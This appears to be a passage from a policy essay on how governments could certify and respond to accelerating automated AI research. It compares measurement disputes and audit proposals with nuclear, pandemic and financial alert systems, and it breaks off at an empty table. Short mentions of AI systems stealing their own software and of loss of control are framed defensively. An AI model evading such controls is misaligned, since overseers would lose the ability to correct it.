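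But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. The company says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to see anything can't be fully independent operationally. Another company might invite a friendlier evaluator, or none. An invited evaluator can make a better finding than the developer would, and can embarrass a company that understates its progress. But a government trigger needs comparable findings on every leading developer, which evaluators working by invitation can't supply.

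Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a different worry that would also apply to a government certifier. Writing about the risk of losing control of AI, she thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature because there are no settled methods to audit against. She would rather have investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. Methods for measuring the pace of progress are somewhat more mature, but METR's range of estimates shows that her point applies there too. A bad certifier can go unnoticed for years if nobody else sees the evidence.

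### When measures conflict

In August the available measures gave different results. IFP observed that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, showed no recent speedup. Either result might have been wrong, but both could also have been right, because they measured different things.

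Epoch tracked the frontier across all companies, while Anthropic tracked its own models. One company can speed up without the frontier speeding up. For example, a company's score might have risen by 10 points a year and now rise by 20 as it catches up with its rivals, while the best score from any company rises by 15 points a year throughout. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with this pattern, but also with the explanations based on benchmark tuning.

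Anthropic could also include models that the public had never seen in its estimate. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. Recent internal models make that much less plausible. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Epoch's more recent evidence is closer to Anthropic's. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra. Epoch has not confirmed a doubling. A lasting acceleration would put one model above the trend, but so would another single jump, and it will take more models to tell them apart.

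A higher score may also mean less than it seems to. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

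A certifier faced with such a conflict should first check whether the methods measure what the milestone describes. If the milestone concerns one developer's pace, a flat trend across the industry doesn't refute a crossing. The milestone should therefore specify whose models count, whether unreleased ones are included, and which date to use for each. Then the certifier can run both methods on the same set of models. It shouldn't average the results, because the average of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, 1.65, wouldn't measure the pace of either.

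Some measures that seem to conflict are compatible. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with progress only doubling. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better methods, tripling that pace with no extra compute takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Cotra uses a range of values, allows for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates about ten times the labour. The poll and the index are therefore compatible, although METR considered the poll very loose evidence and Cotra's assumptions are simple.

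If a real conflict remains, the certifier should publish the range, explain what would narrow it and set a date to look again. New models arrive every few months, so it can be worth waiting for the next one if the government takes low-burden precautions in the meantime.

### Government examiners and accredited firms

ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Federal teams would test models, and a standing oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine how each developer works. Private firms could join later, one area of risk at a time, once an official had certified that enough of them were competent. The government and a firm chosen by the developer would then both examine the developer. Eventually two firms, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, might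 do most of the examinations, but federal examiners would always do some themselves.

Under this plan, private firms could judge whether a developer was following its framework, including whether it had crossed a threshold, but not whether the framework was good enough. Public bodies would still write the milestones and would delegate some of the fact-finding.

ARI also proposes safeguards against auditors becoming lenient. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Examiners would rotate and face limits on taking jobs at companies they had examined. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review, so a lenient firm would risk being exposed by a stricter one. As private firms took over most of the work, they would lose any early protection from liability for negligence.

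ARI argues for bringing in private firms because it expects the government to have enough expertise but too few people to examine every developer continuously in every area. For research automation alone, the workload looks manageable. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen full-time examiners. They would be hard to recruit and would need legal access to data that METR saw by invitation, but a shortage of staff is not a good reason to leave this milestone to companies.

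CAISI is the obvious home for the examiners. IFP wants Congress to fund it with at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. That money would have to cover much other work, because IFP also wants CAISI to write guidelines, help set security standards and lead work on technology for verifying how companies and countries use AI chips. CAISI would also have a conflict of interest, because IFP wants it to advise developers and run a verification consortium with industry. An institute that had advised a company on its research controls might be slow to find them inadequate. Putting the examiners in a separate office, with their own budget and the right to publish a dissent, would help.

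### Auditing what people understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining a company's staff, whereas most certifiers would examine models and data. Independent auditors, ideally embedded in the company, would pick a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. AI agents might have done this work in hundreds of separate runs. The people who directed it and accepted its results would then have to explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

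Together, the team's members would need a thorough grasp of the design, how the implementation behaves and how the work was done, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. Nobody would have to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. If the team failed, it would stop developing that piece of work, and the company would hold back any release that depended on it, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal.

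This would make it possible to date the loss of human review, one of the vaguer milestones. It requires more than current measures do. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when a person supervises and approves the work, whether or not that person understands it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and their study of leading open-source AI projects found more code and fewer human review comments per line.

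The audits would not measure speed, so a company could pass every one while its rate of progress doubled. They could also miss work that nobody understands. If one piece in ten were like this, 20 audits chosen at random would have an 88% chance of catching at least one case. At one in fifty, the chance falls to 33%. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose important work, which makes serious failures easier to find but makes the failure rate unrepresentative of the company as a whole. Staff might cram before a meeting, but they would at least have studied the work.

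### How much proof, and who must provide it

Whether METR's estimate is enough to certify a doubling in Anthropic's pace on the index depends on the standard of proof. If its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is read as a bell curve skewed towards higher values, there is about a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled. On this evidence alone, a government could make a plausible case for a doubling but could not show that one was more likely than not. If Anthropic had to prove that it was below the threshold, it would struggle to do so with much confidence. METR's other evidence could shift these odds, but most of it is redacted.

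The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the data. In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had not proved it. For minor responses, such as extra reporting or an examination, it makes sense for the government to act when a milestone has plausibly been crossed and let the developer show otherwise. For a halt, the government should carry the burden. ARI would let a court uphold an emergency order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In US administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is not especially demanding. But the evidence must concern harm, so a certified doubling would not be enough by itself.

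Developers should be able to appeal, preferably to technical reviewers first and then to a court. Light measures should stay in force during an appeal, or companies could use up the lead time in litigation. When the dispute is over whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI goes further and would halt further development or deployment until it is resolved. That gives the developer a strong reason to settle quickly, but it could also encourage a hostile regulator to start disputes. The appeal body would therefore need a short deadline.

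A finding that a company has *not* crossed a milestone is harder to challenge, because the company has no wish to appeal and outsiders lack the evidence. Publishing dissents would help, as would letting any examiner on the team request a second examination, particularly since METR's own staff disagreed.

A certifier can't weigh evidence it doesn't have. In its February risk report, Anthropic made the small mistake of counting one missing survey answer as a "no". If a government did the same with a missing filing, the company furthest ahead would do best by not filing. It would also be wrong to treat every refusal as a full crossing, since a company might refuse because it wants to protect trade secrets or because an official asked for too much.

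A reasonable rule would treat an unexplained refusal to share evidence as a crossing of the lowest level only, which would bring in examiners with the power to compel access. The developer could avoid this by showing the disputed material to a cleared examiner. Redactions from a public report would not count as refusal if the certifier had seen the originals. Congress can also demand evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's call for it to subpoena Anthropic. These measures would not reach developers in other countries. For those developers, IFP recommends that intelligence agencies collect better intelligence on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation.

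## What do nuclear, pandemic and financial alert systems teach?

Governments already run alert systems for nuclear plants, disease outbreaks, banks and stock markets. To set them up, they had to decide who declares an alert, on what evidence, how quickly, and what must happen next. Most of these systems began after a disaster, and events have since tested most of them.

| System | Levels | Trigger | Who declares | Deadline | What follows |
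|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Four emergency classes | Agreed instrument readings and plant conditions | The plant | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to tell state and local officials | Set preparations, then protection of the public |
| Nuclear accidents that could cross a border | One | A release that could matter to another country's safety | The country where it happens | At once, with no fixed limit | Information for other countries |
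| Disease outbreaks | Emergency, with "pandemic emergency" above it | Judgement, guided by set questions | The head of the World Health Organization | 24 hours for a country to report; none for declaring | Non-binding advice |
| US banks | Five capital categories | Capital ratios | Regulators, under a statute | 90 days to act at the lowest category | Compulsory restrictions, then closure |
| US stock market | Three | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in one day | Nobody; the halt is automatic | Seconds | A 15-minute halt, or closure for the day |

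### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has four emergency classes. According to the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, they work as follows:

- **Unusual event:** something could reduce the plant's safety. Staff prepare to respond.
- **Alert:** safety has fallen substantially, or could. Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities receive current information.
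- **Site area emergency:** functions that protect the public have failed or probably will. Monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation go to their posts.
- **General emergency:** the reactor core has suffered substantial damage or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant to attackers. Protective measures planned in advance begin.

A nuclear plant declares an emergency itself, using criteria that it agrees with state and local governments and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Production and Utilization Facilities*, the plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after operators have readings that meet the criteria. Operators may not treat this as a grace period in which to fix the problem and avoid declaring.

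The plant has another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments, which decide whether to alert the public. In the most urgent cases the alert should go out within about 15 minutes after that, so the public warning could come about 45 minutes after the first readings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the plant up to an hour after the declaration to call the NRC, so the NRC can hear later than local officials. That order makes sense because local officials would run an evacuation.

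When a plant declares an alert or a more serious emergency, it must also switch on a link that sends reactor data to the NRC in near real time, so the government doesn't have to rely on the plant's own account. But even ARI's plan for AI would rely mainly on developers' own reports.

Plants must report less serious events within one, four or eight hours. For example, a plant has four hours to tell the NRC about any safety matter it plans to issue a news release about. The NRC says the vast majority of the reports it receives are routine, so both sides use the reporting channel often and know how it works before an emergency.

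The NRC's emergency classes for nuclear plants give early warning because they depend on conditions inside the plant, such as pressure in the containment building, as well as on radiation outside the plant. Even at a site area emergency, the NRC expects any radiation beyond the site boundary to stay below the level at which the public would need protection.

The four classes were introduced after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Staff there misread their instruments and did not declare a site emergency until almost three hours after the accident began. No US nuclear power plant has declared a general emergency, the highest class, since then, so confidence in that class rests on exercises. Plants hold one every two years with state and local authorities, and must vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle. Some scenarios involve little or no release of radiation,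 so that participants don't learn to expect a large release every time.

### Warnings between countries

The Soviet Union waited more than two days to acknowledge publicly that a reactor at Chernobyl had exploded on 26 April 1986. By then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) followed exactly five months after the explosion. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body for nuclear matters.)

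The convention covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and could affect safety in another country. The country where the accident happens must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply information that would help others limit the harm. Notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify, and a notice obliges no one to do more than pass on information.

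Chernobyl also showed that neighbouring countries can detect a serious accident themselves, which makes concealment less attractive. Foreign instruments could not detect a doubling in the speed of AI research, so a similar convention for AI would depend much more heavily on honest reporting or intelligence.

Disease outbreaks fall under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of learning of it. Four diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require a report to the World Health Organization (WHO). For anything else, officials use a decision instrument with four questions:

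1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. None of the questions sets a numerical threshold, and officials can answer them before they know what is causing the outbreak. That makes them a useful model for AI. A developer that cannot tell whether its research is going 1.7 or 2.1 times faster could still say whether the change is large, whether it has an ordinary explanation and whether people are still checking the work.

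WHO can also act on news reports and ask a government to confirm them. Its director-general, advised by a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". No deadline applies to this decision, and the time it takes has varied enormously:

| Outbreak | First notice | Emergency declared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
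| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |

By the time WHO declared the Ebola emergency, the disease had killed more than 900 people. Internal emails released in 2015 show that WHO officials worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. They had warning of the outbreak and some of the evidence for months, but held back because they expected a declaration to do harm.

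WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for confirmation the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a reply within 24 hours. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. WHO declared one a week later, but many governments did little in response. They took their strongest measures in March, after WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force under the regulations.

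This confusion helps to explain why countries agreed on 1 June 2024 to add a "pandemic emergency" to the International Health Regulations. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amendments, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes the pandemic emergency as a new warning level. It applies to an infectious disease that has spread widely, is overwhelming health systems and is causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing these things. The disease must also require a faster and more closely coordinated international response. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

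The new level is above the existing emergency level. Negotiators also discussed a lower level, for outbreaks that were worrying but not yet an emergency, and left it out. I expect this omission to matter, because the committee's difficulty in January 2020 was at the lower end of the scale.

WHO's record in 2009 shows how a prompt alert can also go wrong. WHO then used six phases to describe how far a new influenza virus had spread, and it declared phase 6, the highest, on 11 June 2009. Some European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, but the phases did not measure severity, and the H1N1 virus turned out to be mild for most people. Critics, including members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and of being too close to drug companies. They pointed out that WHO had recently edited a description of pandemics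 on its website to remove a reference to enormous numbers of deaths. A review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the lack of a severity measure, and WHO dropped the six phases in 2013.

A milestone based on the pace of AI research could cause the same kind of dispute. The pace might double without any harm following, and if the doubling had triggered an expensive government response, people would trust the next warning less.

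Countries can also suffer for reporting. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. WHO had no power to stop them. An AI developer would have a similar reason to delay reporting if it expected the report to bring restrictions on itself alone.

### Banks and stock markets

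In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US regulators often let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that limits regulators' choice. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* sorts banks into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised, by how much capital they have to absorb losses.

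A bank that becomes undercapitalised must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth. If it falls into the next category down, regulators must impose at least one stronger measure, such as making it sell shares or replace its managers. If it becomes critically undercapitalised, they generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they can justify another course. These are minimum responses, and regulators may act earlier on other grounds.

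Silicon Valley Bank failed without triggering this system. At the end of 2022 its parent company reported a core capital ratio of about 12%, and the bank was in the top category. But the ratio excluded about $15 billion of losses on bonds that the bank intended to hold to maturity, nearly as much as the parent's equity of $16 billion. On 8 March 2023 the parent announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

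Supervisors had noticed some of the trouble. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. None of them set off a compulsory response, because compulsory responses depended only on capital.

Stock market halts leave even less to judgement. Exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, explains the present rules. Every second, a computer system compares the S&P 500 share index with its close the previous day. If the index falls 7%, trading stops across the country for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% causes a second halt. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

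The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On all four days the market at some point fell below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts are meant to give traders time to take in information and place orders, not to prevent further falls. The MWCB Working Group found that prices became less erratic after trading resumed and that the halts appeared to have caused no harm. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, is also favourable. Both groups represent exchanges, which run the halts, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without them. Still,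 the basic mechanism worked, since more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time.

Rehearsals helped. While preparing for a test in June 2019, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall, and they adopted common procedures in March 2020. On each of the four days, staff at the exchanges and regulators were on a shared call before the index fell 7%. The weakest part of the process was the manual halt at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures. Its staff had to act on what they heard on the call, so it halted about a minute after the stock exchanges, and about 4,400 contracts traded in that minute.

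The thresholds took several attempts to get right. Until 1998 they were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall, and in October 1997 a drop of only about 7% closed the market early. Exchanges then changed to percentages, starting at 10%, but in the "flash crash" of May 2010 the market fell more than 9% and recovered without setting off a halt. Exchanges adopted the present levels in 2012, at first as a trial, and regulators made them permanent ten years later (Federal Register, 2022). The exchanges must now report on any halt and recommend improvements, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator.

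Compute thresholds for AI could go out of date, as the thresholds set in Dow points did, and the FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower its threshold to keep up.

### Automatic or discretionary triggers

Discretion failed in the Ebola case because the people who could declare an emergency feared the consequences. At Silicon Valley Bank, the problem was an automatic rule that measured the wrong thing. Which failure is worse depends largely on how much harm a mistaken response would do. A mistaken market halt stops trading for 15 minutes, so exchanges can let a computer decide. A mistaken evacuation can kill people, and under the nuclear rules public officials make that decision, even though the plant has only minutes to raise the alarm.

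For AI, this suggests that notices and examinations should be triggered automatically, but that people should decide on anything as disruptive as a halt to research. The milder responses would then not depend on an official's courage, and a flawed measurement could do only limited damage.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows a middle course from banking. When regulators set extra capital requirements during lending booms, they refer to a standard figure, the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its usual level. They don't have to follow it, but they must respond to it in public. Mehta proposes a similar index of how fast AI capabilities are growing across the industry. An official who thought a surge was harmless could leave the rules alone, but would have to explain why. Such a duty would have made it harder for WHO to stay silent on Ebola for so long.

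The choice of indicator matters as much as the choice of who decides. Pressure in a reactor's containment building rises before radiation reaches the public, whereas a bank's capital often falls only after it has made its bad investments. Measured speedups of AI research are persuasive, but they are more like bank capital because they describe months that have already passed. Davidson's test of whether a new model can do research tasks alone is more like containment pressure. Mehta would use both kinds of indicator, setting the normal level of precaution from past trends and tightening it immediately after a worrying test result.

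Bank regulation also shows that companies may skew the numbers that determine their obligations. Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk, and some chose assumptions that made their capital look more adequate. Under international standards, a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets must now be at least 72.5% of the figure a standard method would give. Mehta suggests that AI developers disclose both their own risk figure and one calculated by a standard method, so that outsiders could see any large difference.

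### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The pace of AI research is harder to measure than reactor pressure, bank capital or share prices, which all have agreed units. Nobody disputed that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% on 9 March 2020, but METR could give only a wide range for the speedup at Anthropic. The pace of research is also harder to link to a particular danger. Engineers can calculate how far radiation from a damaged reactor might travel, and the NRC (2026) relies on such knowledge in its July proposal to fit emergency planning zones to each plant's design. No comparable calculation exists for a doubling in the pace of AI research.

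Mehta's main risk measure shows how hard it is to build a substitute. It multiplies a model's effective training compute, *C*, by scores between 0 and 1 for autonomy, *A*, and reach, *R*:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", scales with a model's reach, which is the share of users and other systems it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. If a developer keeps a highly autonomous model for its own research and the model gets a reach score of 0.01, its ECAR would be a hundredth of what it would be at the widest deployment. That is reasonable for judging how much damage a misbehaving model could do directly, but a model that speeds up research can matter a great deal even if it reaches almost nobody. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for very capable models, which helps only if the minimum is high enough.

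The autonomy score has a different problem. Mehta defines it relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, which always scores 1, so the scores would barely move if every developer's systems became more autonomous together. The change would have to show up in the test results that the proposed industry index also uses.

Mehta lists further differences from banking. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, and there is no market in which other firms constantly reprice a developer's risk. Capabilities can change within weeks, while credit booms take years. Central banks can lend to a failing banking system, but no government has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread. Mehta concedes that borrowed ratios and tiers could create false assurance, and answers that a pilot should test the measures before anyone relies on them. That is a good answer while the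 measures remain experimental, but not if a government attaches obligations to them before the pilot has produced results.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, raises a deeper difficulty, the lack of experience in AI governance. Nuclear and health authorities built trust and common procedures over decades, usually after something had gone wrong. Stock exchanges needed more than twenty years and two embarrassing episodes to settle on a 7% trigger. AI governance may have to work the first time, with less time to respond and without clear categories of incident. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

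A trigger can be useful without marking the exact point at which danger begins. US stock exchanges pause trading when share prices fall 7%, although nothing special happens to the economy at that point. The threshold works because everyone knows it in advance and the pause is brief. Governments could choose an AI milestone in the same way if the response were easy to reverse, such as an examination or a request for data. The argument is much weaker for a long halt in research, because the choice of threshold would decide who bore a large burden.

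Procedures transfer to AI more easily than thresholds do. An AI law could copy the nuclear ban on using the reporting deadline as a grace period, and could require developers and officials to keep a tested line of communication open at all hours. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, as the exchanges did by accident in 2019.

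Officials could start practising their response before Congress passes a law. They could work through a fictional notice from a developer, with conflicting benchmark results and some pages redacted, and establish who would receive it, who would assess it and who could order a response. Mehta suggests timing how long participants take to assess a report and put protective measures in place. Such exercises would give officials at least some of the experience that AI governance lacks.

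## What would governments do at each level of warning?

A warning is of little use if officials don't know how to respond to it. Researchers and policy groups have suggested many responses to rising AI research automation, from extra reports to a complete halt, but few have said who should order each response or when it should end.

### How a ladder works

Each level of an escalation ladder needs an entry test, an action, an official responsible for ordering it, an expiry date and a procedure for returning to a lower level. Most proposals for AI include the first two but neglect the rest.

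The entry tests have to be far enough apart for one response to take effect before the next is due. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes this point about a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Staff would have to report a worrying capability well before it reached the level at which work must stop. Such a gap could close quickly. In the growth model used to define *r*, if the pace of progress rises tenfold in the 18 months after full automation, it doubles after about 10 months and triples little more than three months later. A developer that reported once a quarter might file only one report between the doubling and the tripling.

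The more disruptive a measure is, the more senior the person who orders it should be. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a designated colleague, but might have to justify the decision within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the project's board and a senior member of the executive branch would hear about it within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on resuming. This lets the people who first see the danger act on it, while limiting the damage from a mistake or sabotage.

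A restriction with no expiry date tends to last, because an official who lifts it takes the blame if something then goes wrong. An expiry date forces somebody to decide again whether to keep the restriction. Harsh measures should therefore expire sooner than mild ones.

Rules for lowering a developer's warning level are harder to design than rules for raising it. If a developer entered a level at an estimated speedup of 2 and left it at 1.9, measurement error could move it in and out with every new model. A lower exit threshold, such as 1.6 on two assessments in a row, would prevent this. But slower progress does not make an existing model less capable, so it should not be enough reason for a company to relax its security. Restrictions imposed at the higher level may also have caused the slowdown, in which case lifting them would bring the old pace back.

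The test for ending the stronger measures, then, should depend on safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before training resumed, but thinks nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A pause with this test could last a long time.

### The responses, from mildest to strongest

The mildest response is to ask for reports more often. ARI's quarterly filings could become monthly, for example. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, and also whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set amount or a model showed a listed capability. A sudden jump between regular reports would then still trigger a report.

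The next step is to put examiners inside the company. IFP wants CAISI to station staff at frontier developers to learn about major research projects, internal deployment and risk management. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding private auditors or government evaluators in some companies. They base the idea on the NRC, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

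Security requirements cost more. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says developers should be able to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. They should be able to do this by the time AI agents could rapidly (for instance, within a year) improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and help from only a handful of people. Chan and colleagues would require developers to run certain evaluations and deployments on isolated networks. IFP wants the government to prototype a secure data centre that could hold the most sensitive models, and cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version.

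Governments could also limit internal deployment. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally, and that rules might limit how far capabilities can rise within a given period. Such a limit would be hard to apply while estimates of the pace vary as widely as METR's. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints avoid this problem by requiring a supermajority of the board to approve the first internal use of a model and each expansion of its access to data, systems or compute.

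A stronger measure is to move compute and staff from automated research to safety work or applications. This is the core of IFP's plan. Davidson's compute ratio, which favours alignment by more than two to one, would have a similar effect.

The strongest response is a temporary halt. Davidson would have developers stop themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order them to stop. Chan and colleagues propose that governments work out with AI companies and data centre operators how to pause specific research workloads. This narrower halt could leave a company's commercial services running, so officials would probably be more willing to order it.

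### The Institute for Progress's version of pacing

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter on pacing. IFP's August report examined the letter's three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first claim. It considered the other two plausible but based mainly on qualitative arguments.

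IFP then defined pacing as two steps. First, rigorous analysis would identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Second, if a developer exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from those activities. Some of these resources would go to serving customers and building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The rest would go to making further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defences.

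Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose release marked a large jump in hacking ability. Pacing might prevent such jumps from happening every day but still allow several a year.

IFP also sets five tests for any policy that a government adopts now. The policy should:

1. target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
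2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

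Frequent reporting does well on all five. A halt for one developer could fail the fourth, particularly if that developer was the only one to report honestly. A ban on new data centres fails the second, because it would take away computing power that could go to applications and defence. IFP worries that politicians will turn to crude measures like this if the risks appear before anyone has prepared better ones.

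IFP says it is "not arguing that the automation of AI research currently justifies" reallocation, and it does not ask the government or companies to commit to particular guidelines. In August it saw only limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI capabilities in general. METR's later finding at Anthropic weakens that reason for waiting. But IFP's thresholds would concern severe risk, which a doubling in pace doesn't establish by itself.

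IFP's plan is therefore looser than a trigger, because crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider reallocation. IFP expects the guidelines to be useful mainly because government and industry would have to plan together for what to do after a surge in capabilities. CAISI would still have to write the thresholds. It would also have to decide what counts as safety work, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful for AI research too. Compute that a developer sells to customers could also be used to run another company's experiments.

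Even so, reallocation has an advantage over a halt. IFP wants the guidelines to preserve companies' commercial viability, and a developer that can earn money from the compute it moves has less reason to hide that it has crossed a threshold. Reallocation could still shrink the US lead over China, which IFP puts at about eight months. If it halved the pace of US progress for four months while China's pace stayed the same, the lead would shrink by two months.

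### What can't wait for a trigger

Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments: seeing how far automation has gone, steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and adapting to its effects. Steering covers the direction of research as well as its speed. Where companies have too little reason to work on safety or neglected diseases, governments could offer tax incentives, compute, prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Governments should also run war games, and decide whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly expanding automated research.

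Adapting means preparing for AI progress too fast for normal policymaking. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for large job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. They suggest using AI in government to speed up decisions, with safeguards to keep that use within the law. Citizens would also need capable AI systems to detect and contest abuses. Governments would also fund medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats.

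Much of this work has to start before any warning, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A government that waited for a doubling before starting work on security standards could easily be too late. The ladder can determine when a developer must apply a standard, but someone has to write and test the standard first.

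### An illustrative ladder

None of the published plans provides a full set of warning levels, with a response to each, for private developers. Clymer and colleagues attach safeguards to two thresholds, but call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action." Hastings-Woodhouse covers approval, escalation and resumption in detail, but for a government-run project. IFP proposes a response but doesn't specify a threshold for starting it.

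The ladder below is an illustration that combines parts of these plans:

| Level | Entry test | Action | Who orders it | Expires after | Way down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
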